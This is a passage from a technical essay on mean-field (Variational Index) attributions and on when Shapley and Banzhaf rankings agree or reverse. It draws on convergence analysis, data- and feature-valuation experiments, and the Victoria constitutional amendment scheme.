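At T = 0.2, the only solution gives each player a joining probability of 0.7645 and a score of 0.2355. Both players are now likely to join, so the other player is usually already there when one joins. Leave-one-out, which assumes the other player is always there, gives them 0. The Variational Index is about halfway between leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value, so it has some of leave-one-out's trouble with near-copies in a training set.

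At T = 0.1, the simultaneous update never settles. If both joining probabilities start at 1/2, both players score 0.5 in the first round and are then almost certain to join. Each therefore adds almost nothing to the other's contribution in the second round, and scores 0.007. Their joining probabilities fall back to about 1/2, so their scores rise again. The scores end up alternating between about 0.48 and 0.008, so a player's score depends mainly on whether K is odd or even.

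A solution with equal scores exists, but it isn't the best fit. The table compares the possible results at T = 0.1. The last column gives each result's divergence from the coalition distribution, the quantity that the Variational Index is supposed to minimise.

| Result at T = 0.1 | Player 1's score | Player 2's score | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous update, odd rounds | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
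| Simultaneous update, even rounds | 0.008 | 0.008 | 2.01 |
| Solution with equal scores | 0.163 | 0.163 | 0.475 |
| Best fit | 0.48 | 0.008 | 0.398 |

The best fit makes player 1 join with probability 0.99 and player 2 with probability 0.52. Exchanging the players gives an equally good fit. In the coalition distribution being fitted, the three non-empty coalitions are almost equally likely and each player joins with probability 2/3. Independent players can't reproduce this, because if each joined with probability 2/3, both would stay out one time in nine, forming the empty coalition, which is worth nothing. Making one player almost certain to join avoids the empty coalition and lets the other join about half the time, which keeps the entropy high.

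So the Variational Index, as Bian and colleagues define it, is not unique in this game, and either choice violates symmetry. Their theorem doesn't rule this out, because it covers the K-step values and not the exact minimiser. The best fit treats the two players equally above a temperature of about 0.17 and always favours one of them below it.

### When the iteration converges

The fixed-point equation has exactly one solution, and the simultaneous update converges to it from any starting point, if every player's total interaction with the others is below 4T. Player i's total is the sum, over every other player j, of the largest absolute interaction between i and j across all coalitions S.

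To see why, suppose two sets of joining probabilities differ by at most d for each player. Player i's expected marginal contribution can then differ by at most d times i's total interaction. The update divides this contribution by T and applies the sigmoid, whose slope is at most 1/4, so i's new probabilities differ by at most d times i's total interaction divided by 4T. If every player's total interaction is less than 4T, each round shrinks the largest difference by at least a fixed proportion, and repeated rounds bring any two starting points together.

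The two substitutes have an interaction of −1, so the condition guarantees convergence for T > 1/4. In the A-B-C game each player has a total of 2, so T > 1/2 is enough. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since the substitutes still converge at T = 0.2. It can be very conservative in large games. With 25 players whose interactions could all be as large as 1, it would require T > 6.

Plummer, Pati and Bhattacharya (2020), in *Dynamics of coordinate ascent variational inference*, fully work out the behaviour of a two-player version, using a physics model of two magnetic spins that each point up or down. Translated into joining probabilities, their condition for guaranteed convergence is the same as the 4T condition for two players. When it fails, they find several optima, and updating both players simultaneously can oscillate where updating them one at a time doesn't. They assume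 no external field, which in a game means that neither player has a reason to join or stay out when the other joins with probability 1/2. The substitutes do have a reason to join, which is why they can converge at T = 0.2.

A less conservative test applies only near a solution. Pati (2026), in *Stability of Sequential and Parallel Coordinate Ascent Variational Inference*, uses the standard result that an iteration converges from points near a solution if its spectral radius at that solution is below 1. The spectral radius is roughly the factor by which small errors grow or shrink in each round. At the equal-score solution for the substitutes, it is x(1 − x)/T, where x is the joining probability. This gives 0.90 at T = 0.2 and 1.37 at T = 0.1.

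Convergence is also slow with a factor of 0.90. At T = 0.2, the substitutes' scores have a limit of 0.2355, but they are still 0.308 after nine rounds and 0.176 after ten, which is a quarter too low.

Bian and colleagues state that the probabilities always converge to a stationary point of the objective, citing a general analysis of mean-field methods. Updating one probability at a time guarantees this, because each step chooses the best probability for one player while the others stay fixed, so it can't make the fit worse. Updating all the probabilities together can make the fit worse. Pati gives an example of a regression with 200 observations and 50 variables, in which one-at-a-time updating converges quickly and simultaneous updating diverges.

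Updating one player at a time would bring back the problem that simultaneous updating was meant to solve. With the substitutes at T = 0.1, whichever player goes first ends up with 0.48 and the other with 0.008. Another remedy is damping, in which each probability moves only part of the way to its new value. If the substitutes' probabilities move halfway in each round, they reach the equal scores of 0.163, although this is not the best fit. *Principled Parallel Mean-Field Inference for Discrete Random Fields* (2015) reports that damping works well in many cases but doesn't formally guarantee convergence.

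Bian and colleagues chose T so that the algorithm would converge. This is a sensible precaution, but it is also part of the reason the algorithm converged in their experiments.

### Recovering the exact joining probabilities

Bian and colleagues' first experiments use artificial games with 6, 8 and 10 players, small enough to calculate every player's exact probability of belonging to a coalition drawn from the coalition distribution. Each player has a level for each of four or eight hidden qualities, depending on the game. A coalition's value depends partly on its best member for each quality, so a second player who is strong in the same quality adds little. These games are submodular, meaning that a player's marginal contribution never increases as the coalition grows.

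The experiments compared three attributions with the exact joining probabilities: the Variational Index, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values after the sigmoid function had turned them into probabilities. The Variational Index had a lower mean squared error and a higher rank correlation than the other two in every experiment.

The definition of the Variational Index doesn't guarantee this result. The index minimises the divergence between whole distributions, which doesn't always give the most accurate probability for each player, as B's joining probability in the A-B-C game showed. The experiments therefore provide some evidence that the mean-field approximation works well in small submodular games. But they can't show that it is a better attribution, because the target is derived from the coalition distribution. Someone who wants to know how often a player is decisive has no reason to estimate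 that target.

The other experiments compare "decoupling errors", which is Bian and colleagues' name for the divergence. This comparison is circular because the Variational Index is by definition the score that minimises the divergence. Their report that it always had the lowest error confirms that the algorithm worked, but does not show whether the scores are useful.

### Removing data and features

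Bian and colleagues first tested how useful the attributions were for data valuation, using synthetic data, a breast cancer dataset with 569 samples and a dataset of 1,797 handwritten digits. To calculate all three attributions exactly, they generally kept the number of players to 25 or fewer, so a player was usually a group of samples. They formed groups of equal size, at random or by clustering similar samples. They removed the groups in order of their scores and measured how quickly the classifier's test accuracy fell. A faster fall suggests the attribution identified the most valuable data.

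In some settings, accuracy fell fastest with the Variational Index's ranking. In others, the index performed much like the Banzhaf value, and sometimes all three rankings were hard to distinguish. The published curves are labelled with their decoupling errors but not with a measure of how fast accuracy falls, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

The feature experiments treated twelve features of the Adult dataset as players. The task was to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The researchers trained three classifiers: boosted decision trees with an accuracy of 0.893, a small neural network with 0.861 and a logistic regression with 0.842. They then removed each person's features in order of score and tracked the predicted probability of the correct label. The Variational Index usually produced the fastest drop, though in some cases there was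 little difference.

The rankings differed only slightly in the examples Bian and colleagues describe. With the decision trees, all three attributions ranked capital loss and relationship as the top two features for one person. The Variational Index and the Banzhaf value put marital status third, and the Shapley value put it fourth. In average rankings for the neural network, the Variational Index put marital status second and the other two put it third. Bian and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell which ranking is best, since there is no true ranking to compare them with.

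Their convergence results help to explain why the differences were small. The table gives the average squared change in the players' joining probabilities in selected rounds, starting from 1/2:

| Experiment | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer data | 0.0023 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 |
| Digits data | 0.00099 | 5.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 8.9 × 10⁻¹² | 0 |
| Synthetic data | 0.00059 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 6.1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0 |
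| Features, decision trees | 0.0066 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Features, logistic regression | 0.0092 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Features, neural network | 0.0040 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

Bian and colleagues conclude that the algorithm converges in 5 to 10 rounds. Taking square roots of the values in the first two columns shows that the typical joining probability moved by only 0.02 to 0.10 in the first round, and by at most about a twentieth of that in the second. Scores are almost proportional to the probability's distance from 1/2 when that distance is small, so the Variational Index in these runs was typically within a few per cent of the Banzhaf value. The temperature was high compared with the players' contributions, so the tests did not cover low temperatures, where the two differ most.

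A larger experiment used sampling to estimate the scores of 80 players in a synthetic data valuation problem. Bian and colleagues list the top 15 players under each attribution and say that the Variational Index ranking is closer to the Banzhaf ranking than to the Shapley ranking. This holds for the first nine players in the Variational Index list, all of whom are in the Banzhaf top ten and only one of whom is in the Shapley top ten. The last six entries (42, 46, 40, 6, 18 and 23) are unreliable, because player 18 is in both seventh and fourteenth place and the six appear in the same order in the Shapley list, which suggests a copying mistake.

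Bian and colleagues have made their code public, but there appears to be no published independent replication of these experiments.

### Later uses of coalition distributions

Several papers from 2026 build on similar distributions, though mostly for purposes other than scoring players. *NeuroGame Transformer* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026) uses one inside a language model. The players are tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model reads, and their scores determine how much weight the model gives each one. The method mixes each token's normalised Shapley and Banzhaf values in proportions that the model learns, and adds a term for interactions between pairs of tokens. It then solves mean-field equations for the probability that each token is active, and uses that probability as the token's attention weight. Because the weights are probabilities and not scores, they all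 equal 1/2 at infinite temperature.

The model reached 86.4% accuracy on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This measures how well the whole model classifies sentences, not whether its attention weights correctly identify the important words. The paper also says that, in its game, adding tokens never lowers v, but v is calculated from the length of a sum of vectors, and adding a vector that points the other way can shorten the sum.

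The same group applies the coalition distribution to teams of agents in *A Collective Variational Principle Unifying Bayesian Inference, Game Theory, and Thermodynamics* (Bouchaffra, Ykhlef and colleagues, 2026). The paper predicts that an agent's influence first rises and then falls as its observations become more precise. It measures influence with the Shapley value, not a mean-field score. Simulations of 50 neurons, 30 fish and 5 learning agents all show the predicted peak, but they use the same kind of Gaussian model with different settings, so they are closer to one test than to three.

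*Coalition Free Energy and Adaptive Precision in Multi-Agent Cooperation* turns this prediction into a method that adjusts each agent's precision as it runs. On recorded vehicle movements at Swiss roundabouts, the method performed about as well as the best fixed precision, without having to find it beforehand. This is a practical use of a coalition model, but it doesn't test the Variational Index.

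Coalitions can also have unequal weights that don't come from v. *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026) adjusts Banzhaf and Shapley weights for how cohesive each coalition is, so coalitions of parties unlikely to work together count for less. Taking cohesion as a separate input avoids the assumption that valuable coalitions are more likely to form.

### Other attributions that give up additivity

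Among recent methods, the one in *TreeGrad-Ranker* (Li, Yu and Low, 2026) for explaining decision trees is closest to the mean-field values. It looks for a set of features that gives a high prediction when the model uses it and a low prediction when the model uses only the remaining features. It replaces the set with a joining probability for each feature, improves those probabilities step by step, and combines the derivatives of the multilinear extension from these steps into scores. Like the K-step values, the scores satisfy the dummy-player and symmetry axioms and are never negative for a player who never lowers v, but they aren't additive. The method has no entropy term and no coalition distribution to justify.

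Li and colleagues chose this approach because they proved that every linear attribution, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values, has a weakness. With more than three features, there are always two sets of features for which the scores can't reliably show which set does better on their objective. In the worst case over all possible games, a test based on the scores is no better than a random guess, because a linear attribution reduces 2ⁿ numbers to n, so very different games can have the same scores. The proof doesn't establish how often such games occur in practice. In their experiments, the new method did significantly better than existing attributions both when they added features in ranked order and when they removed them.

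Li, Liu and colleagues drop additivity in another way. They approximate v by a constant plus one number for each player in the coalition, and use those numbers as the scores. Minimising the sum of squared errors over all coalitions gives the Banzhaf value. Raising the errors to another power, such as the fifth, gives more weight to the coalitions that fit worst and produces a nonlinear attribution.

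These attributions were tested on boosted decision trees for 12 datasets by adding features in ranked order and measuring how quickly the prediction rose. The fifth-power version beat the Banzhaf value on 11 of the 12, often by a small margin. A nonlinear attribution did best on ten datasets and a linear one on two, but no single method did best on all of them. These results suggest that giving up additivity can improve rankings on this kind of test. The comparison didn't include the Variational Index, so it doesn't show that the mean-field approach is a good way to do this.

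## When the rankings agree and when they reverse

Someone choosing which employee to promote, or which training data to remove, may need only the order of the scores. Whether two semivalues put players i and j in the same order depends on the gap between the players' scores:

ψᵢ(v) − ψⱼ(v) = Σ (p_s + p_(s+1)) × [v(S with i) − v(S with j)]

The sum runs over every coalition S that contains neither player, and s is the number of players in S. The values of coalitions that contain both players, or neither, cancel because they affect the two scores equally. The value of S with i added raises i's marginal contribution to S, which has weight p_s, and lowers j's marginal contribution to S with i added, which has weight p_(s+1).

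### Three players

In a three-player game, the Shapley weights p₀, p₁ and p₂ are 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, so p₀ + p₁ and p₁ + p₂ both equal 1/2. The Banzhaf weights are all 1/4, so their sums are also 1/2. If k is the third player, both values therefore give

ψᵢ − ψⱼ = ½[v({i}) − v({j})] + ½[v({i, k}) − v({j, k})]

The two values agree on the size of every gap as well as on the ranking.

Laruelle and Merlin (2002), in *Different least square values, different rankings*, imagine a car dealer who wants to promote the best of three salesmen. Alone in the showroom, Andrew sells 2.8 cars a day, John 2.6 and Robert 1.6. John and Robert together sell 8.8, Robert and Andrew 7.2, and John and Andrew 7.0. All three together sell 10.

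| Score | John | Robert | Andrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales alone | 2.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Shapley value | 3.7 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Banzhaf value | 4.2 | 3.8 | 3.5 |

Each Banzhaf value is 0.5 higher than the Shapley value, so the gaps between players are the same and John comes first under both. Other semivalues can rank the players differently, even when there are only three. Andrew comes first on sales alone, and Robert comes first under leave-one-out.

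### A reversal with four players

With a fourth player, the combined weights in the gap formula are no longer the same:

| Players in S | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/4 |

The Shapley value puts more weight than the Banzhaf value on what each of two players achieves alone and with everyone except the other, and less weight on what each achieves with one partner.

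Suppose player a earns 4 alone or with either c or d. Player b earns nothing alone but 7 with either c or d. Together a and b earn 8, as does every coalition of three or four players. Players c and d earn nothing, either alone or as a pair. Replacing b with a then raises the coalition's earnings by 4 when there are no partners, lowers them by 3 when the only partner is c or d, and leaves them unchanged when both are present.

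The Shapley values are 3.17 for a and 2.83 for b, and the gap (a minus b) is 4 × 1/3 − 6 × 1/6 = 1/3. The Banzhaf values are 3.75 for a and 4.25 for b, and the gap is 4 × 1/4 − 6 × 1/4 = −1/2.

The reversal also appears on the diagonal of the multilinear extension, where every player joins with the same probability t. There, a's derivative minus b's is (1 − t)(4 − 10t), so a leads when t is below 0.4 and b leads when t is between 0.4 and 1. The Banzhaf value uses t = 1/2, where b leads. The Shapley value averages over all t from 0 to 1, and a ranks higher because its large lead at low t outweighs b's smaller lead at high t.

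The rankings reverse only within a narrow range of payoffs. Let x be the amount that a earns alone, with c, or with d, which was 4 above. The Shapley value ranks a first if x is more than 3.5, and the Banzhaf value ranks a first if x is more than about 4.67, so the two disagree only when x is between those figures. If a earned 3 or 5 instead of 4, they would agree.

### When one player can always replace another

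Player i dominates player j if v(S with i) ≥ v(S with j) for every coalition S that contains neither. No bracket in the gap formula is then negative, so no semivalue can rank j above i. If at least one bracket is positive, every semivalue that gives some weight to every coalition size, including the Shapley and Banzhaf values, ranks i strictly higher. Leave-one-out gives weight to only one coalition size, so it can tie the two players, as it did when it gave B the same score as a voter with no votes.

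In a weighted voting game, replacing a lighter voter with a heavier one never turns a winning coalition into a losing one, so the Shapley and Banzhaf indices rank the voters identically. Allingham noticed this in 1975, and Tomiyama proved it in *On Ordinal Equivalence of Power Indices in Simple Games* (1987). Tomiyama also showed that the rankings agree in every simple game, or yes-or-no vote, with five or fewer voters, so a reversal needs at least six.

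The argument doesn't depend on weights. In *Ordinal equivalence of power notions in voting games* (2002), Lawrence Diffo Lambo and Joël Moulen extended the agreement to all complete simple games, where, for any two players, at least one dominates the other. They describe these games as swap robust, which means that if two winning coalitions exchange one player for another, at least one of them still wins.

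Complete games include many real institutions that weights can't describe, such as the EU Council's qualified majority rule. *Are Weighted Games Sufficiently Good for Binary Voting?* lists the Council's rules, both before and under the Lisbon Treaty, as complete. Freixas (2011), in *Ordinal equivalence of power indices*, says that almost all real yes-or-no voting systems are complete. One exception is the US federal system, where neither a senator nor a House member can always replace the other. He classes it as "semicomplete", a weaker condition under which the two indices still agree.

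### Comparing players size by size

The two values can agree even when neither player dominates the other. Let cᵢ(k) be the sum of i's marginal contributions to all coalitions of k other players. A semivalue gives all those coalitions the same weight, so

ψᵢ(v) = Σ p_k × cᵢ(k)

where k runs from 0 to n − 1. The gap between i and j is then the sum of p_k × [cᵢ(k) − cⱼ(k)]. If i's total is at least as large as j's at every size and larger at one or more, and all the weights are positive, the gap must be positive. This is the whole proof that a player who contributes more at every size has both a higher Shapley value and a higher Banzhaf value.

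Dominance implies this condition, because cᵢ(k) − cⱼ(k) is a sum of the differences v(S with i) − v(S with j) over coalitions S of k and k − 1 players. But the condition doesn't imply dominance. Suppose a proposal needs voter 1 and either both 2 and 3 or both 4 and 5. If 1 and 3 are already in favour, adding voter 2 passes the proposal but adding voter 4 doesn't. If 1 and 5 are in favour, the reverse holds. Neither 2 nor 4 dominates the other, but they have the same number of swings at every coalition size, so every semivalue gives them the same score.

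Carreras and Freixas (2008), in *On ordinal equivalence of power measures given by regular semivalues*, proved that all semivalues with positive weights give the same ranking in simple games where every pair of players is comparable in this way. They call such games weakly linear. In 2010 Freixas extended the result to monotone games with any values, under the name "weakly complete", and proved the converse, that these are the only games in which all those semivalues agree. If i has the larger total at one size and j at another, a semivalue that puts nearly all its weight on the first size ranks i higher, and one that puts nearly all its weight on the second ranks j higher.

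The Shapley and Banzhaf values are only two of those semivalues, so they may rank two players the same way even when other semivalues don't. Both rank i above j if i's derivative is above j's along the whole diagonal, since it is then higher at the midpoint and on average. Freixas gives a game with ten voters in which one voter has 1 swing at coalitions of two others and 7 at coalitions of three, while another has 0 at coalitions of two and 10 at coalitions of three. Neither voter has more swings at every size, but the first voter's derivative is higher for every t between 0 and 1.

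The rankings can agree even when the curves cross. In another of his examples, a proposal needs at least four of voters 4 to 8, plus either voter 1 or both voters 2 and 3. Voter 1's derivative is higher than voter 4's when t is below 1/3 and lower when t is above 1/3. Both values rank voter 4 ahead of voter 1: the Shapley values are 33/210 for voter 4 and 25/210 for voter 1, and the Banzhaf values are 10/64 and 9/64. The rankings reverse only when one player has the higher derivative at the midpoint and the other has the higher average.

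### Canada's Victoria scheme

The best-known reversal comes from a proposed rule for amending Canada's constitution. Canada's federal and provincial leaders drafted it at a conference in Victoria in June 1971. According to the text in the Government of Canada's *Constitutional Conference* (1971), an amendment needed Parliament's approval and that of a majority of the ten provinces, including:

- every province that had ever had at least 25% of Canada's population, which meant Ontario and Quebec
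- at least two of the four Atlantic provinces
- at least two of the four western provinces, with at least half of the West's population between them

British Columbia and any one of the three prairie provinces (Alberta, Saskatchewan and Manitoba) had more than half the western population. No two prairie provinces did, but all three together did. So the West's approval required either British Columbia and one prairie province or all three prairie provinces. The requirement for a majority of provinces added nothing, because the other conditions already required six.

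*Discrepancies among TU Games Solutions* (Merlin, Valognes and Pai, 2004) reproduces power scores that Straffin published for the provinces. The last column below gives each province's number of swings out of the 512 coalitions it could join.

| Province | Shapley value | Normalised Banzhaf value | Swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario and Quebec, each | 31.55% | 21.78% | 88 |
| British Columbia | 12.50% | 16.34% | 66 |
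| Each prairie province | 4.17% | 5.45% | 22 |
| Each Atlantic province | 2.98% | 5.94% | 24 |

The Shapley value puts the prairie provinces well ahead of the Atlantic ones, while the Banzhaf value puts the Atlantic provinces slightly ahead. The Banzhaf value gives Prince Edward Island, with about 0.5% of Canada's population in 1980, more power than Alberta, with about 9%.

The agreement theorem for complete games doesn't apply because the rule isn't complete. Merlin and colleagues show that it isn't complete with two five-member coalitions that both include Ontario, Quebec, New Brunswick and British Columbia. If the fifth member is Alberta, Prince Edward Island can complete a majority but Saskatchewan can't, because only the Atlantic region still needs a vote. If the fifth member is Nova Scotia, Saskatchewan can complete a majority but Prince Edward Island can't.

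The swings at each size explain the reversal:

| Provinces already in favour | Prairie province's swings | Atlantic province's swings | Shapley weight per swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 9 | 1/1,260 |
| 6 | 10 | 12 | 1/840 |
| 7 | 5 | 3 | 1/360 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1/90 |

The Banzhaf value ranks an Atlantic province above a prairie province because it counts all swings equally and the Atlantic province has more in total. The Shapley value reverses the ranking because it gives more weight to swings at large coalitions, where the prairie province has more. Merlin and colleagues give the same explanation, though their table of swings has the prairie and Atlantic headings swapped.

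Most of Manitoba's lead over an Atlantic province in Shapley value comes from one swing. If every province except British Columbia and Manitoba is in favour, Manitoba decides the outcome. This case adds 1/90 to Manitoba's Shapley value, and the whole lead is only 1/84. No Atlantic province has a comparable case, because any eight of the other nine provinces include at least two Atlantic ones.

The derivatives on the diagonal give a fuller picture. If every province approves with probability t, a prairie province is decisive within the West with probability t(1 − t). This covers the case where British Columbia approves and the other two prairie provinces don't, and the case where it is the other way round. An Atlantic province is decisive within its region when exactly one of the other three approves, which has probability 3t(1 − t)². Multiplying each by the probability that all the other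 conditions hold gives the derivatives:

Prairie province: t⁵(1 − t)(6 − 8t + 3t²)

Atlantic province: 3t⁵(1 − t)²(3 − 2t)

The two derivatives are equal when 3t² − 7t + 3 = 0, whose only root between 0 and 1 is t ≈ 0.57. At t = 1/2 the Atlantic province is ahead, 0.047 to 0.043. At t = 0.8 the prairie province is ahead, 0.100 to 0.055. Both derivatives are tiny at low t because an amendment needs at least six provinces, so the Shapley value depends mostly on the range where the prairie province leads.

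The more useful ranking therefore depends on how much support amendments are likely to have. If governments put an amendment to the legislatures only after negotiating its terms, most provinces will probably approve it, and a prairie province will be decisive more often than an Atlantic one. If nothing is known about the amendment and the provinces decide independently, the Banzhaf ranking is more useful, but the difference is only two swings in 512.

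All these figures leave out Parliament. *A Shapley Value Analysis of the Proposed Canadian Constitutional Amendment Scheme* (1973) also omits it, on the grounds that the aim is to compare regions and that including it would give some people two routes to influence. Adding Parliament as an eleventh voter with a veto multiplies every province's derivative by t. The curves still cross at 0.57, and the Banzhaf values all halve, so their ranking stays the same. The Shapley values become 2.9% for a prairie province and 1.9% for an Atlantic one. Their ratio is larger than before because the extra factor of t gives more weight to high levels of support. If Ontario and Quebec had no vetoes, the ratio would be smaller, at 10.5% to 9.3%, but the rankings would still reverse.

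Canada never used the rule. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Victoria Charter* (2019), Quebec's rejection was enough to stop the whole package.

### How far rankings can diverge

In games with more than two possible values, the rankings can disagree almost without limit. Saari and Sieberg (1999), in *Some Surprising Properties of Power Indices*, report a 15-player game for which different indices give over a trillion rankings without ties. They also show that the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings can be exact opposites when there are more than three players.

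Laruelle and Merlin independently reached similar results. They prove that for any n − 1 linearly independent semivalues, and any ranking chosen for each, some game produces all those rankings at once. The game can be monotone, and even convex, which means that a player's marginal contribution never falls as the coalition grows.

The construction starts with a game in which a coalition's value depends only on its size, so all players are equal. It then changes the value of each coalition slightly. Changes to coalitions of size k affect only the terms for that size in the gap formula, so the construction can use a separate ranking for each size from 1 to n − 1. A semivalue combines these rankings according to its weights, so which sizes determine the final order can depend on the semivalue.

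Their four-player example illustrates how small the differences can be. The coalition values printed in the paper don't produce the scores printed beside them, but doubling each pair's distance from 700 does. With this correction, the players earn 250, 240, 110 and 100 alone and 3,500 together, and their scores are:

| Player | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 878 | 828.25 |
| 2 | 881 | 825.25 |
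| 3 | 869 | 837.25 |
| 4 | 872 | 834.25 |

The Shapley ranking is 2, 1, 4, 3 and the Banzhaf ranking is 3, 4, 1, 2. But under each value, the top and bottom players differ by only 12, or about 1.4%. Laruelle and Merlin acknowledge that strong disagreements may require nearly equal scores. They also point out that the construction doesn't work for simple games, because a coalition's value can't change slightly if it must be 0 or 1.

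### How often rankings disagree

Merlin and colleagues estimated how common disagreements are in two kinds of random game. In the first, each coalition's value is an amount that depends on its size plus independent random noise. The gaps between two players under the Shapley and Banzhaf values are then different weighted sums of the same noise. If the noise is normally distributed and the correlation between the gaps is ρ, the gaps have opposite signs with probability arccos(ρ)/π. The correlation is

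ρ = (n − 1)/√(2ⁿ⁻² × Z)

where Z is the sum of 1/C(n − 2, t) for t from 0 to n − 2, and C(n − 2, t) is the number of coalitions of t players that contain neither of the two. This gives the following probabilities that the values disagree about a particular pair:

| Players | Probability of disagreement |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 10% |
| 6 | 22% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 12 | 43% |

The probability approaches 50% as the number of players grows, and at 50% one ranking is no help in predicting the other. This happens because the Shapley value puts heavy weight on the smallest and largest coalitions. With 12 players, 88% of the variance in the Shapley gap comes from four coalition values: the value of each of the two players alone, and the value of the full group without one or the other. The Banzhaf gap weights 2,048 coalition values equally, so those four hardly affect it.

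The players in this model differ only by luck, and Merlin and colleagues suggest that the model probably gives an upper limit on how much the two rankings disagree. If some players really are better than others, their advantage will tend to appear at many coalition sizes and make the rankings more similar.

The second kind of game is a vote that must pass under two weighted voting rules at once, like a bill that needs majorities in two chambers. Merlin and colleagues drew the two sets of weights independently at random and generated 500,000 games for each setting. They counted a disagreement when some voter's positions in the two rankings differed however ties were broken. With every division of the weights equally likely and both quotas at 50%, the share of games with a disagreement rose from 4.5% with seven voters to 33% with nine and 56% with eleven.

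These percentages aren't comparable with those in the table, because a whole game counts if even one pair is disputed, and eleven voters make 55 pairs. The frequency also depends heavily on the quotas and weights. With eleven voters, raising the second quota to 90% reduced it to 2.7%, since one rule then largely determines the outcome. A different method of drawing the weights, which made them more equal, gave 31% with both quotas at 50%.

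The simulations' most questionable assumption is that a voter's weights under the two rules are independent. In one simulated game, a voter has 1.8% of the weight under one rule and 23.4% under the other. Real institutions rarely assign weights that differ this much. The EU used three weighted rules together after its 2004 enlargement, but Freixas notes that all three put the countries in the same order, which makes the combined rule complete and a reversal impossible. The simulations are therefore most relevant to rules like the Victoria scheme, which give different voters importance for different reasons.

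### Rankings when coalition values are uncertain

A ranking can also change because the coalition values are wrong. *On the Ordinal Invariance of Power Indices on Coalitional Games* (Doignon, Moretti and Öztürk, 2022) examines when the order of the coalitions from worst to best is enough to determine the ranking of players. It defines a game as stable for an attribution if every game with the same order of coalitions gives the same ranking of players.

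Three players are enough for this to fail. Both games below put the coalitions in the same order:

| Coalition | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 9 | 9 |
| {a, b} | 8 | 8 |
| {a, c} | 6 | 7 |
| {b, c} | 4 | 6 |
| {c} | 3 | 5 |
| {b} | 2 | 3 |
| {a} | 1 | 1 |

The Banzhaf ranking is a, b, c in the first game and c, b, a in the second. The Shapley ranking reverses too, because with three players the difference between any two players' values is the same under both attributions. So an analyst who knows only how the coalitions rank may not be able to tell which player ranks first, even when the Shapley and Banzhaf rankings agree.

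When a game's coalitions take only two values, the ranking of its players is always stable. Any other game with the same ordering of coalitions can differ only in what those two values are, and changing them shifts or stretches every player's score equally. A voting ranking therefore doesn't depend on how much passing a proposal is worth, although it could change if someone were mistaken about which coalitions win.

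For other games, Doignon and colleagues give a test that uses each coalition value as a cut-off. Each cut-off defines a game in which coalitions with values at or above it get 1 and the rest get 0. The original game v is a sum of these games, each multiplied by the step from one coalition value to the next, plus a constant. Those steps can have any positive size without changing the order of the coalitions. So the order guarantees that i scores at least as high as j if and only if i does so at every cut-off. If j is ahead at any cut-off, making the corresponding step large enough puts j ahead overall.

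The four-player reversal fails this test under both values. With a cut-off of 4, player a ranks ahead of b, because a reaches 4 alone and b doesn't. With a cut-off of 7, b ranks ahead, because b reaches 7 with either c or d, while a needs both. This is why changing x from 4 to 3 or 5 was enough to make the two values agree.

A quicker version works for the Banzhaf value. It uses two lists of coalition values, each sorted from lowest to highest. Player i's list covers all coalitions that contain i but not j, and player j's covers all those that contain j but not i. Player i is certain to rank at least as high as j if each number in i's list is at least as large as the number in the same position in j's. In the four-player game, the lists are 4, 4, 4, 8 for a and 0, 7, 7, 8 for b, so neither player is certain to rank at least as high as the other.

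Dominance depends only on which of two coalitions is worth more. So if player i dominates player j, an error that preserves the order of the coalitions by worth cannot put j ahead of i under any semivalue.

### The mean-field ranking

The mean-field values aren't semivalues, so none of these theorems covers them after the first round. In the Victoria scheme at T = 1, starting from joining probabilities of 1/2, they keep the Banzhaf order:

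| Round | Prairie province | Atlantic province |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Banzhaf value) | 0.043 | 0.047 |
| 2 | 0.052 | 0.057 |
| Limit | 0.054 | 0.060 |

The provinces' scores are small compared with the temperature, so their joining probabilities stay between 0.50 and 0.56. This is close to the midpoint, where the Atlantic provinces are ahead.

When one player dominates another, the mean-field ranking is predictable at high enough temperatures. Suppose i dominates j in a monotone game whose values are all between 0 and 1, and the iteration has reached a fixed point. Keep the other players' joining probabilities at that point, and let Vᵢ be the expected value of the coalition with i in and j out, Vⱼ the expected value with j in and i out, V₀ with both out and Vᵢⱼ with both in. The average interaction between the two players is

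I = Vᵢⱼ − Vᵢ − Vⱼ + V₀

Player i's expected marginal contribution is Vᵢ − V₀ when j is out, and I more than that when j is in. Since j joins with probability xⱼ, and the same reasoning applies to j, the scores at the fixed point are

sᵢ = Vᵢ − V₀ + I × xⱼ

sⱼ = Vⱼ − V₀ + I × xᵢ

Subtracting the second from the first gives

sᵢ − sⱼ = Vᵢ − Vⱼ − I × (xᵢ − xⱼ)

The joining probabilities are xᵢ = σ(sᵢ/T) and xⱼ = σ(sⱼ/T). The slope of the sigmoid is positive and at most 1/4, so xᵢ − xⱼ = θ(sᵢ − sⱼ) for some positive θ no greater than 1/(4T). Substituting this and collecting terms gives

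(sᵢ − sⱼ)(1 + θI) = Vᵢ − Vⱼ

Dominance means Vᵢ ≥ Vⱼ, so the right-hand side isn't negative. The interaction I is the difference between two expected marginal contributions, each between 0 and 1, so it is at least −1. If T is greater than 1/4, then θ is less than 1 and 1 + θI is positive. The scores of i and j must then be in the same order as Vᵢ and Vⱼ at every fixed point.

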